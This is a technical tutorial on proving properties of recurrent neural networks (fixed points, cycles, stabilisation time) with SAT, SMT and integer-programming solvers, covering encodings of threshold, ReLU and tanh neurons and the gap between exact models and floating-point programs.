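# Formal verification of recurrent neural networks with SMT solvers and integer programming: what can be proven about fixed points, cycles and stabilisation time

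## Recurrent networks as step-by-step maps, and what a solver is asked

The connections in a recurrent neural network form loops, so the values of its neurons at one step help determine their values at the next. Such a network may settle into a single state, repeat a sequence of states or, if its neurons hold real numbers, keep changing without ever repeating. Formal verification means proving which of these happens, for every starting state and not only those someone has simulated. Much of this work uses general-purpose solvers, which take the network and the question as logical formulas or linear inequalities and either find values that satisfy them all or prove that none exist.

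One use for such proofs is in associative memory. The Hopfield network, introduced by John Hopfield in 1982, stores patterns as stable states and recalls a whole pattern from a partial or noisy copy (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025, *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*). The memory works only if each stored pattern is a stable state and damaged copies lead back to it. Control engineers also want proofs of stability, because a machine and the neural network that steers it form a loop that should settle. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of stability as hard to verify, and they extended one verification procedure from feedforward controllers to a class of recurrent ones. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the decision tasks they give to humans and animals, hoping that the network will be easier to analyse than the brain. These networks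 are often still hard to analyse, so *Verification of recurrent neural networks for cognitive tasks via reachability analysis* uses formal methods.

### The update map

Write x(t) for the state of the network at step t, that is, the values of all n neurons at that moment. If nothing enters from outside, the next state depends on the present one alone:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

The function f is the update map. Each neuron i computes a weighted sum of the current values, zᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ, usually with a constant added, and applies an activation function to the result. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold θᵢ and 0 otherwise (Hopfield networks use +1 and −1). A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, zᵢ). A tanh neuron outputs tanh(zᵢ), a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The general definition of a recurrent network in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig,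 2026) also includes a new input vector at every step. Holding that input constant gives a map from states to states again.

The formula above assumes synchronous update, in which all neurons change at once. Under asynchronous update they change one at a time, each seeing the latest values of the others, and the order can decide the outcome. Cipollina and colleagues work through a network of three threshold neurons. Neuron 1 feeds neuron 2 with weight 1 and neuron 3 with weight −2, neuron 2 feeds neuron 3 with weight 3, and neuron 3 feeds neuron 1 with weight 4. Start it with only neuron 1 on. If the neurons update in the repeating order 3, 1, 2, everything switches off and stays off. In the order 3, 2, 1 the same start leads to an oscillation that repeats every six updates and never stops. (Hopfield networks, whose weights are symmetric, always settle under asynchronous update.)

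The fixed points do not depend on the order in which neurons update. A fixed point is a state x with f(x) = x, and that equation holds exactly when no neuron would change if it updated alone. Cycles can depend on the order, so any claim about a cycle has to specify the update rule.

### Why a finite network must repeat itself

A synchronous network of n threshold neurons has 2ⁿ possible states. Running it for 2ⁿ steps gives a list of 2ⁿ + 1 states, x(0), x(1), …, x(2ⁿ), so at least two of them must be equal, say x(s) = x(t) with s < t. Because f is deterministic, x(s+1) = x(t+1) and so on, which means the network repeats the same loop of states forever. A loop of length 1 is a fixed point, and a loop of length k ≥ 2 is a cycle of period k. The steps before the network enters the loop are the transient. The transient and the period add up to at most 2ⁿ steps.

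The argument applies to any network with finitely many states, so the neurons need not be binary. Zhang (2026), in *Integer-State Dynamics of Quantized Spiking Neural Networks for Efficient Hardware Acceleration*, applies it to networks whose neurons hold bounded integers, and warns that the transient may be long and look chaotic if only part of it is observed. Even Zhang's smallest simulated setting, with 30 neurons of 4 bits each, has 2¹²⁰ conceivable states, about 10³⁶, and the simulations ran for 1,000 steps. The argument proves that a loop exists but does not provide a practical way to find it.

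The argument does not apply to real-valued networks, at least in theory. A single ReLU neuron that halves its value at each step goes 1, ½, ¼ and so on, approaching the fixed point 0 without reaching it. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) has a fixed point at ½, but every other start between 0 and 1 lies on a cycle of period 2. For example, 0.6 goes to 0.4 and back to 0.6. No other start converges to this fixed point, and the network has infinitely many cycles, which no binary network can have.

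### A network with eight states

A three-neuron network is small enough to draw in full. It comes from Drobyshev and Bokov (2026), in *A Complete Complexity Dichotomy for Cyclic Attractor Detection in Boolean Networks*. A Boolean network updates each binary element by some logical rule; a network of threshold neurons is the special case in which every rule is a weighted sum compared with a threshold. Their example is

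f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂, x₁, x₁ OR x₂)

Neurons 1 and 2 copy each other's last value, and neuron 3 switches on if either of them was on. Threshold neurons can implement these rules if every connection in use has weight 1 and every neuron has threshold 1. Under synchronous update, the eight states are linked as follows, where each arrow is one step.

```
001 --> 000     (000 maps to itself)

110 --> 111     (111 maps to itself)

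010 --> 101 <--> 011 <-- 100
```

The network has three attractors: the fixed points 000 and 111, and a cycle of period 2 that alternates between 101 and 011. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end in it. Each fixed point has a basin of two states, and the cycle has a basin of four. The four states outside the attractors, 001, 110, 010 and 100, each reach one in a single step, so the stabilisation time, meaning the longest transient over all starting states, is 1.

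Asynchronous update removes the cycle. If neuron 1 updates first from 101, it copies the 0 from neuron 2, and the network eventually reaches 000. If neuron 2 updates first, it copies the 1 from neuron 1, and the network reaches 111.

### Proof by failing to find a counterexample

Drawing the graph can answer any question about three neurons, but for thirty neurons the graph would have over a billion states, so a solver works on a description of the network instead. Suppose the claim is that neurons 1 and 3 agree in every fixed point of the example. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), gives the general method, which is to state the assumptions, add the negation of the claim, and ask the solver for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none (the solver reports "unsat", for unsatisfiable), the claim follows from the assumptions.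 The annual competition for neural-network verifiers uses the same approach. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), its specifications describe counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that its specification has no solution.

SAT, the Boolean satisfiability problem, is the plainest version. Every variable is true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by OR, and the task is to make every clause in a list true at once. For the claim above the list is short:

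```
(NOT x1 OR x2)   (x1 OR NOT x2)                        x1 equals x2
(NOT x1 OR x3)   (NOT x2 OR x3)   (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3) x3 is x1 OR x2
(x1 OR x3)       (NOT x1 OR NOT x3)                    x1 and x3 differ
```

The first two lines describe a fixed point and the last line negates the claim.

A modern SAT solver uses clause learning on such a list. It guesses a value, say x₁ = 1, and works out what follows. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Here the clause (NOT x₁ OR x₃) forces x₃ = 1, which makes (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₃) false. The solver traces the contradiction back to x₁ = 1 alone and adds a new clause, NOT x₁, which the original list already implied. This forces x₁ = 0, then x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 follow, and the clause (x₁ OR x₃) fails. Since this contradiction depends on no guess, the list has no solution and the claim is proven. In a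 large problem, a learned clause rules out every later assignment that contains the same bad combination, and the solver can undo many guesses at once. *G-RRM* (2026) describes how the solver also restarts from time to time but keeps its most useful learned clauses. *Dsat* (2026) notes that on an unsatisfiable list, the learned clauses are eventually enough to reach a contradiction without any guesses.

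This works surprisingly well in practice, given that SAT was the first problem shown to be NP-complete. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports that early clause-learning solvers handled hardware-checking problems with tens of thousands of variables and clauses up to a hundred times faster than other approaches. In October 2026 two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (SAT with at most three literals per clause) needs exponential time. This does not yet help with verifying networks, because *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the new kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

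Integer programming expresses the same kind of problem in linear inequalities. In a 0-1 integer linear program (0-1 ILP), every variable is 0 or 1, which suits binary networks. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also allows real-valued variables, so it can describe ReLU neurons, using a binary variable to record whether each one is active. To check the claim about neurons 1 and 3, the solver searches for 0-1 values that satisfy x₁ = x₂, x₃ ≥ x₁, x₃ ≥ x₂, x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₃ = 1.

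The standard algorithm here is branch-and-bound, which *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes. The solver first drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers, which leaves a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. If the solution to this relaxed problem is whole, the solver is done. Otherwise it picks a fractional variable and splits the problem in two, with the variable rounded down in one half and up in the other. In the example, the relaxed problem has the solution x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = ½, which corresponds to no state of the network. Splitting on x₁ shows that no whole-number solution exists, because the inequalities force x₃ = 0 when x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1 when x₁ = 1, and both contradict x₁ + x₃ = 1. When there is something to minimise, such as the margin by which a property holds, the solver also uses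 bounds. The relaxed optimum is never higher than the true one, so the solver can discard any branch whose relaxed optimum is no better than a solution it already has. *E-Globe* (2026), a verifier for ReLU networks, stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive, which proves the property, or the upper bound is negative, which yields a counterexample.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with other kinds of statement, including linear arithmetic over the reals. The fixed points of the earlier neuron, max(0, 1 − x), satisfy a formula with two cases: either 1 − x ≥ 0 and x = 1 − x, or 1 − x < 0 and x = 0. In a typical SMT solver, a SAT engine chooses between the cases and a linear-programming routine checks the arithmetic. Here the solver finds x = ½ in the first (active) case and a contradiction in the second. When the arithmetic fails, the solver adds a learned clause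 that rules out the conflicting combination of constraints, so the SAT engine doesn't try it again.

### What the answer is worth

A verification method is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. A sound method can be incomplete. For example, consider a method that solves only the relaxation of the integer program above. If the relaxation were infeasible, the method would prove the claim, since dropping a requirement can only add solutions. But the relaxation is feasible, with the meaningless solution of three halves, so the method must return "don't know". *FAME* (2026) makes the same distinction between exact MILP solvers, which are complete, and methods that over-approximate the network's behaviour, which may fail to prove a true claim.

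SAT and 0-1 ILP are complete for any question about a binary network that can be written as a finite formula. ReLU networks keep this property. Bollig shows that deciding whether some real-valued state satisfies given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so the problem is hard but decidable. For tanh networks, Bollig lists the decidability of the full logic as unknown. Deciding it is equivalent to an old problem of Tarski's about real arithmetic with the exponential function.

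A solver that is sound in principle can also have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. For "unsat" answers, SAT solvers can write out a proof that a separate program checks, even when it is far too long for a person to read. The proof for a problem about Pythagorean triples is over 200 terabytes. For a linear program, the proof can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. In the branch x₁ = 1 above, adding twice the inequality x₁ ≥ 1 to x₃ ≥ x₁ and 1 ≥ x₁ + x₃ gives 1 ≥ 2. The multipliers 2, 1 and 1 therefore certify that no solution exists. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that a simple checker can confirm such certificates in exact fractions, regardless of rounding in the solver.

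Rounding inside the network is harder to handle, because most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the running program uses floating-point numbers, typically of 32 bits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x / (1 + |x|), which always increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A recurrent network feeds errors of this size into its next step, so a fixed point of the real-valued model need not be a fixed point of the program. Threshold networks with modest integer weights avoid the problem because their sums are exact.

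Verifying the program code directly would close the gap, but the tools for that are weak. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 examples, 80 of them Hopfield networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. As a compromise, the competition's 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly but allow its output to miss by up to 10⁻⁴. If the output does miss within that tolerance, the tool still gets points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

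### Five questions as formulas

Write fᵗ(x) for the state after t steps from x, and d(x, p) for the number of neurons in which the states x and p differ. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". For a binary network, the things people want to know about its long-run behaviour come down to these:

| Question | Formula | Answer for the eight-state network (synchronous) |
|---|---|---|
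| Is there a fixed point? | ∃x: f(x) = x | Yes, 000 and 111 |
| Is there a cycle of period k (k ≥ 2)? | ∃x: fᵏ(x) = x, and fʲ(x) ≠ x for every j from 1 to k − 1 | Only for k = 2 |
| Do all states settle at a fixed point? | ∀x ∃t: f(fᵗ(x)) = fᵗ(x) | No; 101 never does |
| Is every state on its fixed point or cycle within T steps? | ∀x ∃k ≥ 1: fᵀ⁺ᵏ(x) = fᵀ(x) | Yes for T = 1, no for T = 0 |
| Does every state within r flips of the fixed point p return to p? | ∀x: if d(x, p) ≤ r, then ∃t: fᵗ(x) = p | Not even for r = 1, at either fixed point |

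The formula for cycles needs the extra condition because a fixed point also satisfies fᵏ(x) = x for every k. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) defines cycles of real-valued networks by the same two conditions, though it counts a fixed point as a cycle of period 1. The formulas about settling must change for real-valued networks. The neuron that keeps halving its value never satisfies fᵗ(x) = 0 from a positive start, so the formula must instead require the value to come within some small distance of 0 and stay there.

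A short calculation proves the answer for T = 1. Two steps of the example give f²(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁ OR x₂), and a third gives f³(x) = (x₂, x₁, x₁ OR x₂), which equals f(x) for all eight states. Every state is therefore on its fixed point or cycle after one step. The last row fails because flipping neuron 1 of 000 gives 100, which enters the cycle after one step, and flipping neuron 1 of 111 gives 011, which is already on the cycle.

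Fixed points and cycles of a given period suit a solver well, because it searches for one state and either finds it or proves that none exists. The remaining questions make a claim about all states, so the solver has to search for a counterexample without knowing how many steps to check. A state that never settles must remain unsettled after every t, and no formula can list infinitely many values of t. In a binary network, the recurrence argument shows that a state that has not reached a fixed point after 2ⁿ − 1 steps never will. But writing out that many steps for 30 neurons takes more than a billion copies of the update map. Real-valued networks have no such limit, and some questions about their long-run behaviour are undecidable.

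## Turning one update step into constraints

Fixed points, cycles and settling times all depend on the update map f, which must be written as clauses or inequalities before a solver can use it. The usual encoding gives each neuron two variables, xᵢ for its present value and yᵢ for its next one, and adds constraints that hold exactly when y = f(x). Adding yᵢ = xᵢ for every neuron restricts the solutions to fixed points, and chaining copies of the constraints represents several steps of the network. Each neuron's next value depends only on its own weighted sum, so it is enough to work out the encoding for one neuron.

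### Threshold neurons as inequalities

Take a threshold neuron with whole-number weights and a whole-number threshold θ, and write s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ for its weighted sum. Its next value y should be 1 if s ≥ θ and 0 if s ≤ θ − 1. (Because s is a whole number, nothing lies in between.) The sum also has a smallest possible value s_min, which is the total of the negative weights, and a largest possible value s_max, the total of the positive ones. Two inequalities then express the neuron:

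```
s ≥ θ − (θ − s_min)(1 − y)
s ≤ θ − 1 + (s_max − θ + 1) y
```

If y = 1, the upper line becomes s ≥ θ, and the lower line becomes s ≤ s_max, which is always true. If y = 0, the upper line becomes s ≥ s_min, which is always true, and the lower line becomes s ≤ θ − 1. Inequalities that a binary variable switches on or off in this way are called big-M constraints, after the constant M that multiplies the variable.

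Neuron 3 of the eight-state network computes x₁ OR x₂. It has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, so s_min = 0 and s_max = 2, and the inequalities become

```
x1 + x2 ≥ y3
x1 + x2 ≤ 2·y3
```

For neurons 1 and 2, which copy each other, the same method gives y₁ = x₂ and y₂ = x₁. A network of 30 threshold neurons needs 60 binary variables and 60 inequalities, although its graph has over a billion states.

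Hopfield networks use the values −1 and +1, which can be written as 2xⱼ − 1 with xⱼ equal to 0 or 1. The neuron then switches on when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ (θ + w₁ + … + wₙ)/2. The left-hand side is a whole number, so if the right-hand side is a fraction, rounding it up doesn't change the condition. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) derives inequalities of this kind for binarized networks, whose neurons output ±1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. Those networks are feedforward, so signals pass from layer to layer without loops, but a single neuron works the same way in both kinds of network.

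The rounding trick also removes real-valued parameters without approximation. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example neuron with two inputs of ±1, weights of 1 and −1, and a bias of −0.5, followed by a rescaling step with four more constants from training. With these values, the neuron outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Rounding the threshold to −1 leaves the output unchanged for every input. If the weights are decimals, multiplying the inequality by a power of ten first makes them integers, but it also makes the constants larger.

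### Threshold neurons as clauses

For a SAT solver, neuron 3 takes the same three clauses as in the fixed-point example, with y₃ in place of x₃. Neurons that need several active inputs can take many more clauses. Suppose y should be 1 exactly when at least 10 of 20 inputs are 1. Without extra variables, the formula needs 352,716 clauses for this neuron, one for every set of 10 inputs (if all of them are 1, so is y) and one for every set of 11 (if all of them are 0, so is y).

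A condition of the form "at least this many are true" is a cardinality constraint, and Narodytska and colleagues encode it with a sequential counter. The counter has a new variable r(i, j), which is true exactly when at least j of the first i inputs are 1. Each such variable follows from earlier ones:

```
r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) OR (xi AND r(i−1, j−1))
```

In words, the first i inputs contain at least j ones if the first i − 1 inputs do, or if those contain at least j − 1 and input i is 1. The neuron's output is r(20, 10). Each of these equations takes at most four clauses, so the neuron now needs 200 extra variables but only about 750 clauses. An input with weight −1 fits the same scheme. Because −x equals (1 − x) − 1, the counter counts the negated input and the threshold rises by 1. In this form, Narodytska and colleagues' example neuron, which has five real constants, becomes x₁ OR NOT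 x₂.

If the weights differ in size, the condition is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which compares a weighted sum of Boolean variables with a constant. The counter still works once negation has made all the weights positive. Now r(i, j) means that the weighted sum of the first i inputs is at least j, and j − 1 in the equation becomes j − wᵢ. This encoding needs up to n × θ extra variables per neuron, or 50,000 for 100 inputs and a threshold of 500. Sometimes smaller weights describe the same neuron. For example, weights of 3, 2 and 2 with a threshold of 4 are equivalent to three weights of 1 with a threshold of 2, because both neurons need at least two active inputs to reach the threshold, and any two will do.

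Adding the weights in binary, as a processor does, requires far fewer variables. But the bits of a partial sum often stay undetermined until the solver has fixed most of the inputs, so it detects contradictions late. An integer programming solver accepts the weighted sum directly, so there is no need to choose an encoding for it.

### Why big-M constraints slow a solver down

Branch-and-bound first solves a relaxed problem that allows fractional outputs, and big-M constraints can let these outputs fall far from the neuron's true values. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the inequalities for neuron 3 become ½ ≤ y₃ ≤ 1, so y₃ can be ½ when it should be 1. The error can be larger for an OR neuron with 100 inputs, because its constraint x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ ≤ 100y lets y fall to 0.01 when one input is on. Any neuron that takes this output as input then receives almost no signal.

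Once the solver has fixed x₁ at 1, it can round y₃ up from ½ to 1 by itself. The loose relaxation does more harm by weakening the bounds the solver uses to discard branches. The difference between the relaxed optimum and the true one is called the integrality gap. When this gap is large, the solver has to fix many variables in a branch before it can rule the branch out.

A cut is an inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For neuron 3, the cuts y₃ ≥ x₁ and y₃ ≥ x₂ remove the half-on solution. Adding them gives the big-M constraint, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2y₃, which is therefore weaker than the two cuts together. Even perfect cuts for every neuron do not guarantee an exact relaxation of the whole network. The search for a fixed point in which neurons 1 and 3 disagree used these cuts, and its relaxation still had a solution with all three neurons at ½.

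Kim and Luedtke's experiments are consistent with this. They give a complete set of cuts for a single binarized neuron, but the number of cuts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so their program adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates. They tested this on nine handwritten-digit classifiers, checking whether small changes to an image could alter its class. With or without the cuts, the average integrality gap ranged from 116% to 180% of an upper limit on the objective, depending on the network. Adding the cuts raised the typical solving time from 212 to 259 seconds.

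Information about several neurons together did help. The method goes through the network one layer at a time. Using the facts already established about the previous layer, it checks whether each neuron's sum can reach the threshold and whether it can fall short. If a neuron is always off or always on, its binary variable is removed. The method then looks for pairs of neurons that exclude or imply each other. With both kinds of fact added, Kim and Luedtke report average gaps of 14% to 32%, a typical solving time of about 26 seconds, and a typical search of 7 branch-and-bound nodes instead of about 9,200.

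Recurrent networks may benefit less. Each of these tests started from images close to a given one, which made many neurons constant, whereas a search for all fixed points starts from every state. Relations between pairs of neurons can still hold. In the eight-state network, no neuron is constant after one step, but neuron 3 is on whenever neuron 1 or neuron 2 is, because all three have the same two inputs. A solver could therefore add y₃ ≥ y₁ and y₃ ≥ y₂ from the first step onwards.

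### ReLU neurons

A ReLU neuron outputs y = max(0, z), where the weighted sum z is now a real number. If z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, a single binary variable δ is enough. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use these constraints:

```
y ≥ 0     y ≥ z     y ≤ u·δ     y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
```

When δ = 0, the neuron is inactive, so y must be 0 and the constraint y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. When δ = 1, the constraints give y = z. If the bounds on z show that it never changes sign, the neuron needs no binary variable.

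For the neuron max(0, 1 − x), with x between 0 and 2 and y = x, these constraints give the same fixed point as the SMT formula. Setting δ = 0 requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ ½, which is impossible. Setting δ = 1 gives x = ½.

Tight bounds matter because they limit how far the relaxed neuron's output can be from the true output. At z = 0 the true output is 0. With bounds of −4 and 4, the relaxed neuron can output as much as 2 (at δ = ½), but with bounds of −1 and 1 it can output at most ½.

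In a feedforward network, interval arithmetic computes the bounds by carrying each input's range through the layers. It is fast, but its bounds are loose because it treats every quantity separately. Bunel and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −2 and 2. The neurons compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), the output is minus their total, and the claim is that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to reach 4 at once, so it gives a lower bound of only −8. The relaxed program takes into account that one sum is the negative of the other and gives a bound of −4, which proves the claim without branching.

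A recurrent network has no input layer, so the user has to choose a region of states, and the result holds only there. If a solver finds no fixed point with every neuron between 0 and 10, one could still exist at 11. The bounds may also widen with each step, unless the network never leaves the region. Under the update max(0, 1 − x), a state that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, so the same bounds hold at every step.

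SMT solvers don't need the constants. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, write ReLU as an if-then-else expression, which the solver splits into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0. If k neurons could be in either case, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, although one learned clause can rule out many of them. Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, builds the ReLU rule into its arithmetic and splits cases only when it has to. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, are both forms of branch-and-bound, so the practical differences are in how a tool computes bounds and which neuron it splits next.

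General-purpose SMT solvers work well on small ReLU networks. Guidotti and colleagues tested four of them on 30 queries about feedforward networks with 16 to 64 hidden neurons. Each solved 26 to 29 of the queries, with a limit of one hour per query.

### Smooth activation functions

In the same trial, the solvers did much worse on smooth functions. Only two of the four, MathSAT and cvc5, accept the exponential function, which both tanh and the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) require. Of 30 queries about logistic networks, cvc5 settled none and MathSAT settled seven, all by proving that the property held. Guidotti and colleagues report no settled queries for tanh networks. MathSAT perhaps found no counterexamples because a counterexample needs the exact value of the exponential, which is usually irrational, while a proof needs only bounds on it.

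A solver can reason with intervals instead of exact values. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues used the solver iSAT3 in this way to check a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. For example, suppose a single neuron that computes tanh(2x) has a fixed point between 0.1 and 0.4. Then x = tanh(2x) is at least tanh(0.2), about 0.197. Feeding this lower limit back in raises it to 0.374, and repeating the step raises it to 0.63, which is above 0.4, so the interval contains no fixed point. iSAT3 rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding errors in the solver cannot invalidate such a proof.

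Between 0.5 and 1 this neuron does have a fixed point, near 0.9575. Two rounds of the same reasoning shrink the interval to 0.909–0.959, and further rounds shrink it more, but never to a single point. Eventually the solver stops and returns a small box as a "candidate solution". Scheibler and colleagues explain that each constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but there may be no point that satisfies all of them. The method is therefore incomplete. A candidate may be a false alarm, although an "unsat" answer is still a proof.

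Approximating the activation function can make the method unsound for the original network. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song et al., 2021) replaces smooth functions with lookup tables, so the solver does not have to handle the exponential. But the proof then concerns the network with the table, and in a recurrent network even a small error can change the number of stable states. Consider a table for tanh(2x) with inputs and outputs rounded to one decimal place. An input of 0.9 gives 0.947, which rounds to 0.9, and an input of 1.0 gives 0.964, which rounds to 1.0. The table therefore has fixed points at both 0.9 and 1.0, while the smooth neuron has only one in that range. Unless the constraints allow for the table's error, a result proven for the table can be false for the smooth network. A safer approximation encloses the curve between straight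 lines above and below it. The constraints then allow some behaviour that the network does not have, which can produce false alarms but not false proofs.

### The exact model and the running program

An exact encoding captures a network's mathematical definition, but the program may differ from that definition even without rounding. Manino and colleagues tested software verifiers on Hopfield networks that use tanh or x / (1 + |x|) instead of the threshold function, for compatibility with the tool that converted them to C. The exact result of tanh in C also depends on the program's math library.

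Threshold neurons pose a problem when their input sum is exactly at the threshold. Take a ±1 neuron with two weights of 1 and no bias. When its inputs disagree, the sum z is 0 and the output is sgn(0), the sign function at zero. The neuron computes OR if sgn(0) is defined as +1, and AND if it is defined as −1. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2021) defines sgn(0) as +1. However, its constraints are l·β ≤ z ≤ u·(1 − β), with 1 − 2β as the output, and both β = 0 and β = 1 satisfy them at z = 0, so the solver can return either output.

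If neuron 3 of the eight-state network had this encoding, a solver could report a period-4 cycle, 101 → 011 → 100 → 010 → 101, that the real network does not have. Running the network from 101 would expose the error. A proof that no cycle of a given period exists would still be valid, because the loose constraints allow every transition the real network makes. Kim and Luedtke avoid ties by comparing sums that are always even with a constant that is always odd. ReLU neurons do not have this problem, because both cases give 0 at z = 0.

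Rounding in the sums can also flip a neuron. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, this is 0 in single precision (32 bits), which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, and 1 in double precision (64 bits). A neuron with these three weights, a threshold of 1 and all inputs on would be off in single precision and on in double precision. Whole-number weights are safe in single precision only while every partial sum stays within 2²⁴, about 16.8 million.

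The order of addition matters too. Szász and colleagues hid neurons that react to precision or to the order of addition in a digit classifier, so that its accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% on some machines. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers that they tried missed both the precision-sensitive neurons and the hardest version of the order-sensitive ones. They designed these networks to deceive, and an ordinary network may differ less from its model. But on parallel hardware the order of addition can change from run to run, so the same state of a recurrent network may have two different successors. The program then has no single update map, and the argument that a finite network must eventually repeat itself no longer applies. Szász and colleagues suggest that interval bounds would be reliable if they followed the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding, which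 requires a program that always runs in the same way.

Solvers make rounding errors as well. MILP solvers usually calculate in floating point and accept a constraint as satisfied if it is off by no more than a small tolerance. Big-M constraints magnify that tolerance. Suppose a solver accepts y = 0.000001 as 0. In the constraint s ≤ θ − 1 + My with M = 1,000,000, this value lets s reach θ while the neuron still counts as off. Tight values of s_min and s_max keep M small and reduce the risk. An earlier attack that targeted the numerical errors of MILP solvers fooled three of the tools in the comparison by Szász and colleagues.

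Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/64. Additions are exact unless they overflow, so their order does not matter. The rounding error in multiplication has a known limit. Results can still differ from the real-valued model's. Sena and colleagues describe a two-neuron network whose output must be at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, it gives 2.745 in exact or 32-bit floating-point arithmetic but about 2.69 with steps of 1/64, which violates the requirement.

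Rounding in fixed-point arithmetic can even create stable states in a recurrent network. The neuron that halves its value at each step never reaches 0 in exact arithmetic. If its values are stored as multiples of 1/64 and rounded down, it goes from 1 to 0 in seven steps. If the program rounds halves up instead, the neuron stops at 1/64, because half of that rounds back to 1/64. The program then has a second fixed point that the real-valued model lacks. SMT solvers can find such states because they can represent this arithmetic exactly, as operations on strings of bits. However, Sena and colleagues point out that, in theory, verifying a network in fixed-point arithmetic takes more computation than verifying its real-valued model.

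## Finding every fixed point and cycle of a binary network

Adding the constraint y = x to those that describe the update step lets a solver find one fixed point. One is usually not enough, because an associative memory may have stable states that nobody stored, and a model of a cell may have a cycle that no simulation entered. The designer then needs a list of all fixed points and cycles, and a proof that the list is complete.

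### Fixed points, one at a time

In *Using synchronous Boolean networks to model several phenomena of collective behavior*, Kochemazov and Semenov (2014) write the search for fixed points as a SAT problem. Their threshold networks model crowds in which a person acts if enough neighbours acted a moment earlier. At a fixed point every neuron keeps its state, so they express yᵢ = xᵢ as two clauses for each neuron, (xᵢ OR NOT yᵢ) and (NOT xᵢ OR yᵢ).

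For the eight-state network, suppose the solver returns 111 first. Adding the blocking clause (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃), which is false only at 111, forces the solver to return a different state next. The second call returns 000, which the clause (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) blocks. In the third call, the fixed-point clauses still require all three neurons to be equal, but both states that satisfy them are blocked. The solver therefore reports "unsat", which shows that the list of fixed points is complete.

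The claim that there are no other fixed points depends entirely on this last "unsat", so a machine-checkable proof is most useful for that answer.

Integer programming replaces blocking clauses with no-good cuts, inequalities that require the next solution to differ from an earlier one in at least one neuron. For 111 the cut is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2, and for 000 it is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. These cuts do little to tighten the relaxed problem. The point with every neuron at ½ is at distance n/2 from every state, so in a network of two or more neurons it satisfies every possible no-good cut. The solver therefore has to rely largely on branching to find the next solution.

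Schurr and Vaginay (2025), in *Looking for Signs*, avoid restarting the SAT solver for each call by using its incremental interface, which keeps the solver's working state between calls. Clauses learned earlier stay valid because a blocking clause only removes solutions. Schurr and Vaginay also attach an extra variable to the constraints that make the next state equal the present one, so they can switch those constraints on or off for each call. They need this because their networks, which abstract chemical reactions, can have several possible next states. A state that leads back to itself may also lead elsewhere, and a second call has to rule that out. A synchronous threshold network doesn't need the second call, because each state has only one next state. Schurr and Vaginay's successful searches for a single fixed point took 34 milliseconds on average and 0.9 seconds at most.

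The method needs one solver call for each fixed point and one more to confirm that none remain, so it becomes impractical when there are many fixed points. In a network of n neurons where each neuron copies its own state, all 2ⁿ states are fixed points.

### Cycles of a chosen period

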